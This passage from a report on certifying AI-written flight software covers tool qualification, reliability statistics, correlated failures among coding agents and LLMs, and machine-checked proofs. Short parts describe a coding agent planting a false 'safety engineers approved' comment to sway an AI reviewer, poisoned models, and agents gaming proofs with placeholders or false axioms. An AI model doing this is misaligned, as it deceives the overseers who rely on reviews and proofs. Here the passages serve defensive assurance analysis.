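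Once the AI also writes tests, it matters how much the AI decides. In DO-178C, a *test case* gives the inputs and the expected result, and a *test procedure* lists the steps for running it. Engineers could choose the four test cases for the spoiler logic and have an agent turn them into scripts. Pothon cites this kind of tool as an example of criterion 3, so a company that didn't want to read the scripts would need to qualify the agent at TQL-5. That may be achievable, because test cases can follow a fixed format. But a fixed format would also let an ordinary program write the scripts, and that program would be easier to qualify.

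If the agent also chooses the expected results, it is interpreting the requirement. Suppose the low-level requirement gives the wheel speed for landing as 40 and omits the unit. The engineers meant metres per second, but the agent assumes knots, which is about half as fast. If the same agent wrote the code, the code would contain the same error and every test would pass. A person therefore has to check the expected results against what the engineers meant. The check takes minutes for this logic, and at level A someone other than the engineer who instructed the agent should do it.

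If an AI also reviews the code and nobody repeats its review, the company must qualify the AI as a tool. The FAA's roadmap for AI safety says to treat AI as a tool, not a human. On that principle, the AI reviewer cannot be the independent person in DO-178C. If it only replaces a human reading of the code, it falls under criterion 3 and needs TQL-5. If the company also drops tests because the review found nothing, criterion 2 applies and the reviewer needs TQL-4.

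An agent whose code nobody checked would need to be qualified at TQL-1, but it needs no qualification if a qualified review tool checks its code. However, the company would have to write operational requirements for the review tool, for example that it report every place where the code departs from the low-level requirements, and then show that the tool meets them. This raises the same problem as before, because there is no finite list of the ways code can depart from an English sentence.

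The writer and reviewer would also have to be separate. Pothon explains that where an objective requires independence, DO-330 requires stronger protection between a tool that produces something and a tool that verifies it. Two copies of one model are likely to share mistakes, and two different models may share some too. The writer can also influence the reviewer through the code. If the writer adds a comment that the safety engineers have approved the half-second delay, the reviewer might accept the delay without checking.

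Pothon describes a gradual way to earn more credit. A company can qualify a tool at TQL-5 and keep a record of its use. If some other verification activity never finds an error during that time, the company can propose to drop it and use the record to support the case for TQL-4. A company could first use an AI reviewer as an extra check alongside human reviewers, which needs no qualification, and record every fault that the humans found and the AI missed. The record would apply to only one version of the model, so the company would have to start a new record after each upgrade.

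An engineer's signature on the AI's review would not remove the need for qualification. EASA, writing about AI in aviation generally, warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". An engineer who signs without examining the code has not verified it, so the company is still relying on the tool. Even with a qualified reviewer, the safety engineers would have to judge derived requirements such as the half-second delay.

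## What testing cannot show about very rare failures

A company could also try to justify AI-written software by its results, such as years of running the spoiler program without a failure, regardless of who wrote it or which tool reviewed it. This argument can work for software that needs only moderate reliability, but the acceptable failure rate for the most dangerous software is so low that nobody can run the test long enough.

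### How long a failure-free test has to run

Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda t}$. After a failure-free test, engineers want an upper limit on λ at some level of confidence C, such as 95%. They find the rate at which a failure-free run of that length would have had only a 5% chance of happening, and they reject any higher rate. Setting $e^{-\lambda t}$ equal to 1 − C gives the limit:

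$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{t}$$

At 95% confidence, the upper limit on a program's failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of hours it has run without failing. A thousand failure-free hours therefore show only that the program fails less often than about once in 333 hours.

Civil aviation's best-known target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To show that rate by testing, at 95% confidence, a company would need three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years on one machine. At 99% confidence, it would need 4.6 billion hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces both totals from an annex to IEC 61508. Even at the target rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year life would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High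 Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They note that the official figure excludes software faults, so it serves as a yardstick for software.

The formula assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that the test inputs resemble those in service, that someone notices every failure, and that nobody changes the program. Daniels and Tudor doubt that real software has a constant failure rate. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run perfectly for 35,040 hours, and fail on 29 February 2020. The last condition is a problem for coding agents, because they can change a program so easily. Strictly, testing must start again after every change, unless the company can show that the change could not affect the earlier results.

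Running many copies at once shortens the calendar time. Ten thousand copies would need 34 years. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,500 hours a year, would need more than 850 years. But a fault that takes time to develop may not appear in any of the parallel copies. If a program adds one to a 32-bit counter every 5 milliseconds, the counter overflows after 249 days. If a million copies each ran for a day, none would reach the overflow.

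Simulation helps more. A thousand servers, each simulating a thousand hours of flight per hour, could finish in about four months. Looking back, Littlewood and Strigini accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then about the test equipment, including the *oracle*, which is whatever decides whether each output is correct. If the simulator's developers didn't know about worn connectors, the faulty brake controller could pass a billion simulated hours.

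### The two papers from 1993

Engineers still cite two papers from 1993 on the limits of what testing can show. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers whether engineers could find and fix faults during testing and then extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, removing the first few bugs had cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take another 340,000 years. In the other paper, Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because frequent faults show up first, which leaves the rare ones. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

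Littlewood and Strigini also used Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what an observer believed beforehand. For an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the observer must therefore first see a billion hours without failure. The test can be shorter only if the observer starts with a strong belief that the program is good, and has grounds for that belief.

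### Ways around the limit

The 2011 article emphasises one kind of prior belief, the probability that a program has no relevant faults at all. This suits most good engineering practice, which aims to prevent and remove faults but gives little evidence of how often a remaining fault would cause a failure. *Conservative Bayesian* methods start from such a belief. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example a 90% chance that the program is free of dangerous faults, and the method assumes the worst about everything else.

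Suppose that, in the worst case, the other 10% of the probability sits just above the target of one failure per billion hours. Raising confidence from 90% to 95% then takes about 750 million failure-free hours, a quarter of the original figure. The requirement falls much further if the assessor instead calculates the chance of a failure in the next hour, averaged over both possibilities. After t failure-free hours, the failure rate that would raise this average most is roughly 1/t, because a program with a much higher rate would probably have failed already and one with a much lower rate would seldom fail. The average chance is then at most 0.04/t, which falls below one in a billion after about 39 million hours. The fleet of 1,000 airliners would fly that many hours in about 11 years.

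That could justify keeping a program in service, but it does not help much before the first flight. The argument also depends heavily on the starting figure of 90%, since an assessor who began at 95% would need no testing to claim 95% confidence. For code from a new kind of author, such as a coding agent, it is hard to see what evidence would support either figure.

Another approach is to design the system so that it depends less on its software. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft British nuclear guidance that allowed no claim of a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. A *demand* is an occasion when the system has to act, such as a reactor shutdown. By the same formula, 30,000 failure-free demands would support that claim, which would take three weeks on a simulator running one a minute. A separate mechanism then protects the plant when the software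 fails. This is the most practical of the replies, and it also suits AI-written code, because testing can support a modest claim whoever wrote the program. It works less well for flight controls that must act correctly many times a second and have no simpler device to take over.

Splitting the job between a computer and a hard-wired relay does not remove every difficulty. Two parts that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million only if their failures were unrelated. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that reliability analysis is manageable only if few parts interact and their interactions are simple.

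### Why authorities ask how software was made

DO-178C does not require a measured failure rate because, in a passage quoted by Daniels and Tudor, available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The standard also states that developing software to level A does not give it a failure rate that safety engineers can use as they would use one for hardware. The authority therefore examines the program's requirements, reviews and tests, and whether the checks were independent. This evidence can reveal a mistake that would take thousands of years to appear in service.

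This approach is weak because good practice is itself poor proof of a very low failure rate. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini summed up the aviation policy as requiring a very low failure probability and then using "some other, insufficient method of certification". They gave the example of a development method that has produced n programs, all of them excellent. For someone with no earlier opinion of the method, the chance that the next program will also be excellent is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, that chance is 11 in 12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance of falling short, far too high for a program that must almost never fail.

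Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini found little improvement. Users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what failure rate they could claim after following the practices for a given safety integrity level, and nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Daniels and Tudor draw almost the opposite lesson from the same difficulty, arguing that failure rates for software are misleading and that engineers should show before service that a program is safe for its intended use. But a regulator choosing between two processes still has to judge which one leaves fewer dangerous faults, and that is a judgment about probability even if nobody gives a figure.

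AI authorship weakens the process evidence because a track record supports a new product only if that product resembles the earlier ones. People wrote the programs behind aviation's good record, and their colleagues checked them. If an agent writes the code, part of that record may still apply, because reviewers and tests remain. If AI also takes over the reviews, much less of the record applies. The company would have to build a new record, which, according to the formula, would become strong evidence only slowly.

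### Two checkers that miss the same faults

Adding a second AI as a checker may provide less evidence than it seems to, because the second checker may miss the same faults as the first. To calculate how often both miss a fault, multiply the first checker's miss rate by the share of those missed faults that the second also misses. Suppose each checker misses 1% of faults. If their misses are independent, that share is also 1%, so both miss 0.01 × 0.01 of all faults, or one in 10,000.

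| Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses | Faults that both miss | Left out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 50 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 100 |

If the second checker also misses half of the 100 faults that the first one left, it is still worth having because it removes the other 50. But a company that had assumed the two checkers miss faults independently would expect only one fault to remain, instead of 50.

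Two checkers can miss this many of the same faults even if they share no training. Suppose 98% of faults are easy and both checkers always find them, while 2% are hard and each checker finds only half. Each then misses 1% of all faults. Even if the checkers work independently on the hard faults, both will miss a quarter of them, which is 0.5% of all faults, or one in 200, and shared training increases this overlap.

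### Programs that failed together

Engineers first faced this problem with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. Some designers hoped that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they did in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

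Researchers asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to check radar points against fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a trusted version.

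Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Four students had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not with the computer's limited precision. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and programs from different universities shared failures.

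Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of making inaccurate statements. Knight and Leveson had anticipated the obvious objection that students are not professional engineers. They noted that the participant with the most experience of real-time programming had also written a program with several shared faults. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, but they argued that companies would probably duplicate only small, critical functions anyway. They limited their conclusion to this application and did not claim that voting never works.

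Later evidence supports that narrower reading. Hatton's 1997 analysis of the same data, which Daniels and Tudor describe, found that a vote among three versions was on average five to nine times more reliable than one version. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini also see clear evidence of some gain in *Modelling software design diversity*. But Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied the faults and concluded that small changes in how teams work would probably do little to make their versions fail independently. Daniels and Tudor reported in 2022 that EASA was promoting dissimilar software and would not accept a good development process alone as protection against one error disabling all flight controls, while the FAA took a different view.

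*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. It combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs from the original specification.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed the 200 tests | 27 | 48 |
| Never failed on a million inputs | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
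| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if independent | 127 | 115 |

More of the agents' programs were perfect on this test, but those that failed often failed on the same inputs. Many of them made the same geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a given circle, they used the circle passing through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agents. Among pairs of programs from different agents that both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

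Ron and colleagues still present the result as evidence in favor of voting. The 17,296 possible groups of three averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for single programs. But one very bad program accounts for much of the gap, and without it the single programs would have averaged about 173. Voting is good at overruling such an outlier, but it cannot help when two of the three programs make the same mistake, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. Four of the fifteen programs from OpenAI's Codex did not pass the initial screening, but the other eleven never failed on the million inputs. On this problem, picking one of those eleven would have reduced failures more than combining three programs at random. However, the specification has been public for decades, and some models' training data may have included discussions of it.

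### Language models that share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in question-answering across a much wider range of models, more than 350 in all. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that better models will not automatically work better as a pair.

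Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models that were less accurate than it was, because it marked errors they shared with it as correct. An AI code reviewer could likewise approve code based on a misread requirement if it misread the requirement the same way the coding agent did.

The 60% figure cannot go directly into the two-checker table. It measures how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, but the table needs the share of one model's misses that the other also misses. In a code review, a fault goes undetected if both reviewers miss it, even if they miss it for different reasons.

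Voting among models has given mixed results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often chose a wrong answer. High confidence does not reliably indicate a correct answer either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that an OpenAI model and Anthropic's models made some of the same errors with high confidence, and all four models tested got six of 46 difficult questions wrong. That comparison is only exploratory because it used so few questions. Legal and science questions are also quite different from code review, so the agents' radar programs are the most relevant of these results.

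### Evidence that two checkers fail differently

Using checkers from two suppliers is weak evidence that the checkers are independent. A company could get better evidence by collecting known faults from real projects, keeping them out of the models' training data, and planting them in code for both checkers to review separately. The important result would be how many faults the second checker finds among those the first missed.

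Two checkers may miss the same fault because it is hard to find or because the checkers are alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares how often two models share a wrong answer with the rate expected from their error rates and from how strongly each question leads other models to wrong answers. For code, the company could record how often other reviewers miss each fault. If the only faults both models miss are ones that nearly every reviewer misses, replacing one of the models with a third will probably not help, and the company needs a different kind of check, such as a physical test.

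The number of faults in a test limits how low a shared miss rate it can demonstrate. If two checkers reviewed 1,000 planted faults and never missed the same one, the company could say with 95% confidence that fewer than three in 1,000 faults would get past both. To claim fewer than one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 faults with no shared misses. Even independent checkers with 1% miss rates would usually fail that test, because they would share about three misses by chance on average.

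Butler and Finelli describe the same problem for programs in service. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Engineers might then assume that the versions fail independently and rate the system hundreds of times safer than it is. Although experiments can show that two versions fail together, they cannot confirm independence at the failure rates that aviation requires.

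A person and a model could go through the same trial if the person finishes before seeing the model's comments. They would plausibly miss different faults, since an experienced brake engineer may know things about cars that are not in any file the model can read. The planted faults would have to include wrong requirements as well as coding errors, or the engineer would get no credit for asking about worn connectors.

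## Machine-checked proof in place of human inspection

A *formal proof* is a mathematical argument that code meets a written specification, and a program checks every step. The proof covers every input the specification allows, whereas a trial with planted faults shows how often a checker misses them in a sample. If such proofs became cheap, companies might no longer need people to compare AI-written code with its requirements line by line.

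### A proof about a rudder limiter

Suppose a function in a flight-control program keeps an airliner's rudder from turning too far. It receives a command x and a limit L, both in hundredths of a degree, and returns a result r that goes to the rudder. All three are 16-bit whole numbers, which run from −32,768 to 32,767.

The engineers write a specification in two parts. The *precondition* states what must be true when the function starts, which here is only that L is not negative. The *postcondition* states what must be true when it finishes:

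1. r lies between −L and L.
2. If x was already between −L and L, r equals x.
3. If x was outside that range, r is the limit nearer to x.

A coding agent then writes this function:

```
a = absolute value of x, stored in 16 bits
if a <= L, return x
if x > 0, return L
otherwise return -L
```

A *prover*, a program that searches for a proof, follows each route through the function and tries to show that the postcondition holds at the end. On the first route, it must show that x lies between −L and L whenever its absolute value is at most L. This always holds in ordinary arithmetic, but 16-bit arithmetic has one exception. The absolute value of −32,768 is 32,768, one more than the largest number that fits, and on most processors the result wraps round to −32,768. That is less than any permitted L, so the function returns x unchanged, which is a command to turn the rudder by more than 300 degrees.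 The proof fails, and the prover can report x = −32,768 as the reason.

A thousand random tests would have about a 1.5% chance of including that input. An experienced tester would probably try the extreme values and find the fault, but the proof does not depend on anyone thinking of them.

The corrected function compares x with the limits directly:

```
if x > L, return L
if x < -L, return -L
otherwise return x
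```

If x is above L, the function returns L, which is the nearer limit and lies within the range because L is not negative. The same argument works for x below −L with the signs reversed. If neither comparison is true, x is within the range and the function returns it. These three arguments cover more than two billion combinations of x and L.

The proof needs the precondition. If L were −5 and x were 0, the function would return −5, but a correct result would have to be both at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible. Every call to the function therefore needs a proof that the limit it supplies is zero or more.

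A prover would also catch the exclusive-or mistake in the spoiler software, because it would report an ordinary landing as a case where the code does not meet the requirement.

### Why an untrusted model can write the proof

In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly called Coq), the author writes the proof as a series of steps, and a small program called the *kernel* checks each one. Finding a proof can be very hard, but *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues) describes checking a finished one as "usually trivial". *seL4 kernel is formally verified* (Heiser, 2009) adds that a proof's length doesn't affect how trustworthy it is, because an evaluator can re-check it with somebody else's small checker. Other tools, such as Dafny, pass the question to an automatic solver. This saves the author work, but the company has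 to trust a larger, more complicated program.

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) points out that a machine-checked proof gives the same guarantee whether a person or a language model wrote the code. A model can submit 99 bad proofs before a good one, and the checker will reject the bad ones with only computing time lost. An AI code reviewer doesn't offer this protection, because a company cannot easily tell a bad review from a good one. To claim certification credit, the company could qualify the proof checker instead of the model, a shortcut that Wagner and colleagues studied.

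Proofs could also reduce the Pentagon's worry about "poisoned" models, because the checker would reject sabotaged code that violated the specification. But the rudder specification does not limit how long the function takes or prohibit it from changing data elsewhere in the program, so a poisoned model could still do harm in those ways.

An agent can also cheat by using Lean's placeholder to leave a statement unproved, but a simple scan can find the placeholder. The agent could also add a false *axiom*, which is harder to catch. An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof. If an agent added the axiom that absolute values never overflow, it could "prove" the faulty rudder function correct. Someone has to check whether each axiom is true.

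### The cost of proof by hand

The best-known example of verified software is seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, gives its size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof finished in 2009 covered 7,500 lines of the C code and was itself 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages. People wrote the proof by hand, and a machine checked it.

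Design, documentation, code and proof together took about 25 person-years. The proof took about 20 of these, including new tools and research, while the kernel took just over two. The developers estimated that they could build and verify a similar kernel in eight person-years.

The proof work uncovered 144 faults in the C code, after student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16. But it also made some later changes laborious. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it invalidated facts that other parts of the proof relied on. A coding agent that rewrites code every day would be of little use if each change required that much human work.

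The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of tests and use, nobody has found a case where the verified code does not match its specification. In that time, it found small defects in every kind of code the proof did not cover, including the boot code and the code that relies on assumptions about the compiler and hardware. The project still runs hundreds of tests for every change. Some check these assumptions, and others check whether the specification describes what the developers wanted.

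### What AI provers can do

Early results with language models were uneven. In DafnyBench, a model has to fill in the hints that Dafny's solver needs for 782 programs with specifications. Claude 3 Opus completed 68% when the benchmark came out, and later models have done much better, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). In a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 problems, the model receives a formal specification and writes both the code and the proof. The reported success rate in Lean was 27% at release.

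Proofs about real systems are harder because they depend on facts scattered across a large project. For this reason, *PROMISE* (2026) tests AI provers on 223 seL4 theorems. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes one seL4 theorem that experts prove in three steps. Two reasoning models identified its source but failed to prove it after about a minute of reasoning.

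Agents can do better when they can run the checker, read its error messages and try again. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan and Kan (2026) gave whole lemmas, the smaller theorems that make up a large proof, to Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7. The agent proved every lemma without help from a Coq expert, including all 318 in the reglang library, where earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight. People had already written and proved those lemmas, and the library is public, so the model may have seen some of the proofs in training. The result still suggests that finding a proof may soon no longer take most of the effort.

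In these tests, people had decided what to prove. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), agents instead turned an English requirement into code, a formal specification and a proof. The resulting interpreter, a program that runs other programs, handled 47 instructions and passed all 265 tests that a language model wrote for it. In an earlier evaluation on CLEVER, a benchmark that also includes writing the specification, models solved about one problem in 161 from start to finish. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) retested the benchmark with newer agents and argues that the benchmark's scoring method understates what they can do.

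### The FORGE pipeline

Most engineers who build critical software do not use Lean or Dafny. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed FORGE, presented in June, so that developers can keep working in Java and never have to read a formal model. It has seven phases:

1. Engineers write a numbered list of requirements.
2. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, writes the Java program in stages, from the overall structure down to the control logic. It may use only a restricted form of Java. Ordinary tools check that the program compiles, follows the restrictions and has a link for each requirement.
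3. A converter turns the Java text into a structured model.
4. A second converter extracts a *state machine*, which lists the controller's modes and what moves it from one to another.
5. FORGE generates three formal descriptions, one from the Java model and two from the state machine.
6. Three tools check them. Dafny checks each change of mode against its precondition and postcondition. FDR4 looks for situations where the whole controller gets stuck or loops without responding. Isabelle proves that every mode has a way to continue and that certain facts always remain true. An audit then looks for statements that are trivially true.
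7. FORGE turns each failure into an instruction that points to the relevant Java lines, and Claude revises the program.

The experiment used three published robot designs: a ground robot (23 requirements), a safety controller for an underwater vehicle (51), and a robot that searches for gas leaks (81). The programs were 221 to 618 lines long. Wei and colleagues ran the full process five times for each design, and all 15 runs passed every check within two or three rounds. The automatic checks took about two to 15 minutes of computing time per run, not counting the time Claude spent writing.

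None of 30 single attempts without feedback passed. In another 15 runs, Claude received errors from the compiler and converters but not from the three provers, and every final program failed at least one prover. So the improvement came from the provers' feedback as well as the chance to try again. In one case, the gas-leak robot's final mode contained no instructions. Dafny and FDR4 accepted this, but Isabelle could not prove that the mode had a way to continue.

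FORGE derives the formal descriptions from the Java code, so a program can pass all three tools without doing what the engineers wanted. If Claude had misread a safe distance of 40 metres as 40 feet, the state machine would contain the same mistake and could still pass all three tools. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their links from requirements to code reveal missing functions but not incorrect ones. FORGE's strongest evidence therefore concerns general faults, such as a controller getting stuck.

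Wei and colleagues list other limits. Nobody has proved that the converters preserve the program's meaning or qualified them as tools. All three designs are controllers of a similar type, and Claude was the only model used to write the code. Preparing the requirements took considerable work, and a person still started each run and reviewed the result. They describe the output as evidence for an assurance engineer to review, "not evidence to be trusted unexamined".

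### What aviation accepts as proof

In aviation, RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (DO-333, 2011) already lets companies replace some tests and reviews with formal methods, including proofs.

Airbus had begun doing this under the older DO-178B, with special agreement from the authorities. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes its *unit proof*, which replaced tests of individual functions in parts of the software for the A400M, A380 and A350. Engineers write the low-level requirements as preconditions and postconditions during design, then write the C code. A tool then tries to prove that each function meets its requirements. The method took less effort overall than testing, mainly because the tool could rerun the proofs after each change. A coding agent could write the C code without changing how Airbus verifies it.

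A proof does not run the code, so the coverage rule for level A tests does not apply to it. DO-333 replaces structural coverage with four other checks:

- The company proves every requirement it wants credit for and justifies the assumptions behind each proof.
- It shows that the requirements are complete, so that they specify an output for every input condition.
- It shows that data flows only where the design intended.
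- It searches for code that no requirement calls for, by review or by analysis other than formal analysis.

Parts of the proof process remain manual. At Airbus, engineers check that the requirements specify every output in every case, and an independent reviewer looks for unreachable code. Someone also has to confirm that each formal requirement means the same as the English one it came from.

A company that uses proof must also still run tests. The proof usually covers the source code, but the aircraft runs the compiler's translation of it, so the company must show that the translation preserves the proved properties. Brown and colleagues, who helped draft the supplement, wrote in 2010 that testing would remain mandatory and the main way to verify the executable program. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), which is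 not official guidance, confirms that the objectives for that program stay the same when a company uses proof. Airbus still tests the assembled software against its high-level requirements, including its timing and its interaction with the hardware.

Uptake has been slow, and Military Embedded Systems puts much of the blame on a lack of agreement about how to apply DO-333. NASA commissioned Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies*, which works through examples for a flight guidance system, to show companies and authorities what acceptable evidence might look like. A company that combined proof with AI-written code would probably have to settle many of these questions with its authority first.

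### When the specification is too weak

A proof shows only that code meets its specification, so it can't rule out faults that the specification allows. If the rudder specification had only its first line, that r must lie between −L and L, the checker would accept a function that always returned 0, and the rudder would never move. With the first two lines but not the third, the checker could accept a function that responded to a command to turn 30 degrees right with a turn of 25 degrees left.

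An agent that writes both the specification and the code may leave such gaps unintentionally. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They built a formal specification for each of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, all with known correct repairs. Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to repair the bugs under several conditions.

| What Claude worked from | Repairs that passed the hidden tests |
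|---|---|
| The bug report | 85.0% |
| The bug report and a specification it wrote itself | 83.8–85.6% |
| The bug report and the location of the fault | 88.2% |
| A correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |

The ranges come from three different proof systems. Giving Claude a correct specification helped a lot, and only part of the gain came from showing it where to look. Having Claude write its own specification did not help. AI auditors accepted only 56% of the specifications that Claude had written separately. The most common failure was that a specification covered only some of the behaviour the bug report asked for.

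Tests alone also missed many faults. When further tests compared Claude's repairs with the known correct ones, the share that passed fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. Nearly a third of the repairs that had passed therefore behaved differently from the correct version on some input. With careful English requirements, 97.8% of repairs passed the hidden tests, but only 80.0% also passed the comparison tests.

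Ma and colleagues built the correct specifications with access to the finished repairs. The makers of a new controller do not have correct code in advance, so their specifications might not be as good. AI auditors judged the specifications and whether each repair matched the code that Claude had proved, and those judgments are less certain than the proofs.

A complete specification can still require the wrong thing. An agent could prove that the brake controller meets its 50-millisecond requirement, but someone who knows about worn connectors would still have to question whether 50 milliseconds is the right limit.

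The assumptions need the same attention. The rudder proof assumes that the processor does 16-bit arithmetic correctly, that the compiler translates the function correctly and that no other program overwrites the result. The seL4 project considers its assumptions much more likely to cause problems than the proof itself. Some assumptions can be tested, but it takes an engineer who understands the hardware to know which ones to test.

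### Why some critical code could be automated first

There is a serious argument that AI will take over critical software before ordinary software, although the reverse seems more natural to expect. Ordinary software seldom has a precise specification. The owner of a booking website may want a page that customers find easy to use, and no prover can check that. The makers of level A aircraft software already have to write down what each component does and account for any code that no requirement explains. If they put those requirements in formal language, an agent has an exact target and a prover can check whether the code meets it. In *SWE-Proof*, Claude did best when it had a correct specification, which supports this argument.

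Machine-checked proof can also save more work in critical software than in ordinary software. Moy and Ledinot report that aviation projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. A proof could spare an aircraft maker months of testing and review, while the owner of a booking website would gain little from one. Writing proofs is also well suited to training AI, because a program can check each attempt automatically. Leading AI provers already solve more than 90% of one standard set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*.

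The argument works even on an isolated network. A weaker model there could keep trying until the checker accepted its proof, and the company would not have to trust the model's supplier for anything the specification covers. The network's limited number of processors would restrict how many attempts the model could make.

There are two main objections. One is that formal specifications take scarce expertise to write, and the *SWE-Proof* results suggest that current models cannot yet reliably supply it. The other is that proof mostly improves a step people already do well. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that no deaths had been attributed to faulty implementation of software requirements since DO-178B appeared in 1992, and that errors in finished systems tend to lie in the requirements. In aviation, proof would therefore mainly make code cheaper to check, and the requirements would still need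 people who understand the aircraft.

How far the argument holds depends on how much of a program's job can be written as an exact rule.

| Kind of code | What a proof could settle | What people would still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Limiters, mode logic, message readers | Nearly all of the behaviour | Whether the rule is right for the machine |
| Operating-system kernels, compilers | Most of the behaviour, with a much larger proof | Hardware assumptions, timing |
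| A new version of an existing program | That both versions give the same results | Whether the old results were right |
| Flight-control formulas | That the code calculates the formula correctly | Whether the formula suits the real aircraft |
| Target tracking, pilot displays | That the program does not crash or exceed set limits | Whether its output is accurate or useful |

The argument is strongest for the first three kinds. An agent could write the rudder limiter and its proof, and redo both after every change, while an engineer checked three lines of specification instead of the code. DO-333 would still require tests on the aircraft's own computer and a search for code that no requirement calls for. An agent could also prove that the missile's tracking software ends the pursuit after a set time, but the air force would still have to choose that time.

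## How good AI-written code is, and how well people check it

A proof can replace line-by-line reading only where somebody has written an exact specification. For the rest of a critical program, such as the missile's tracking software, safety depends on how many faults the writer leaves in and how many the checkers find. Most research on the quality of AI-written code has tested older models, and most research on checking has looked at ordinary business software.

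### Code that follows the rules but does not work

The *MISRA* rules, which come from the car industry, restrict how programmers may use C and C++ in critical systems. They mainly rule out constructs that are ambiguous or whose effect the language leaves undefined. A *static analyser*, a tool that examines code without running it, reports violations.

For *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) asked five free chatbots, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, for programs that calculate a checksum, a number the receiver of a message recalculates to check that the message arrived intact. The programs were supposed to comply fully with MISRA C++, but none did. They were 52 to 69 lines long, and the violations ranged from 13 for DeepSeek to 67 for Meta AI.

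The violation totals make the code look worse than it was. Of ChatGPT's 18 violations, 12 came from a single line of test data, and only one broke a required rule in the checksum code itself. ChatGPT corrected that violation when Umer pointed it out. DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations, but it did not compile.

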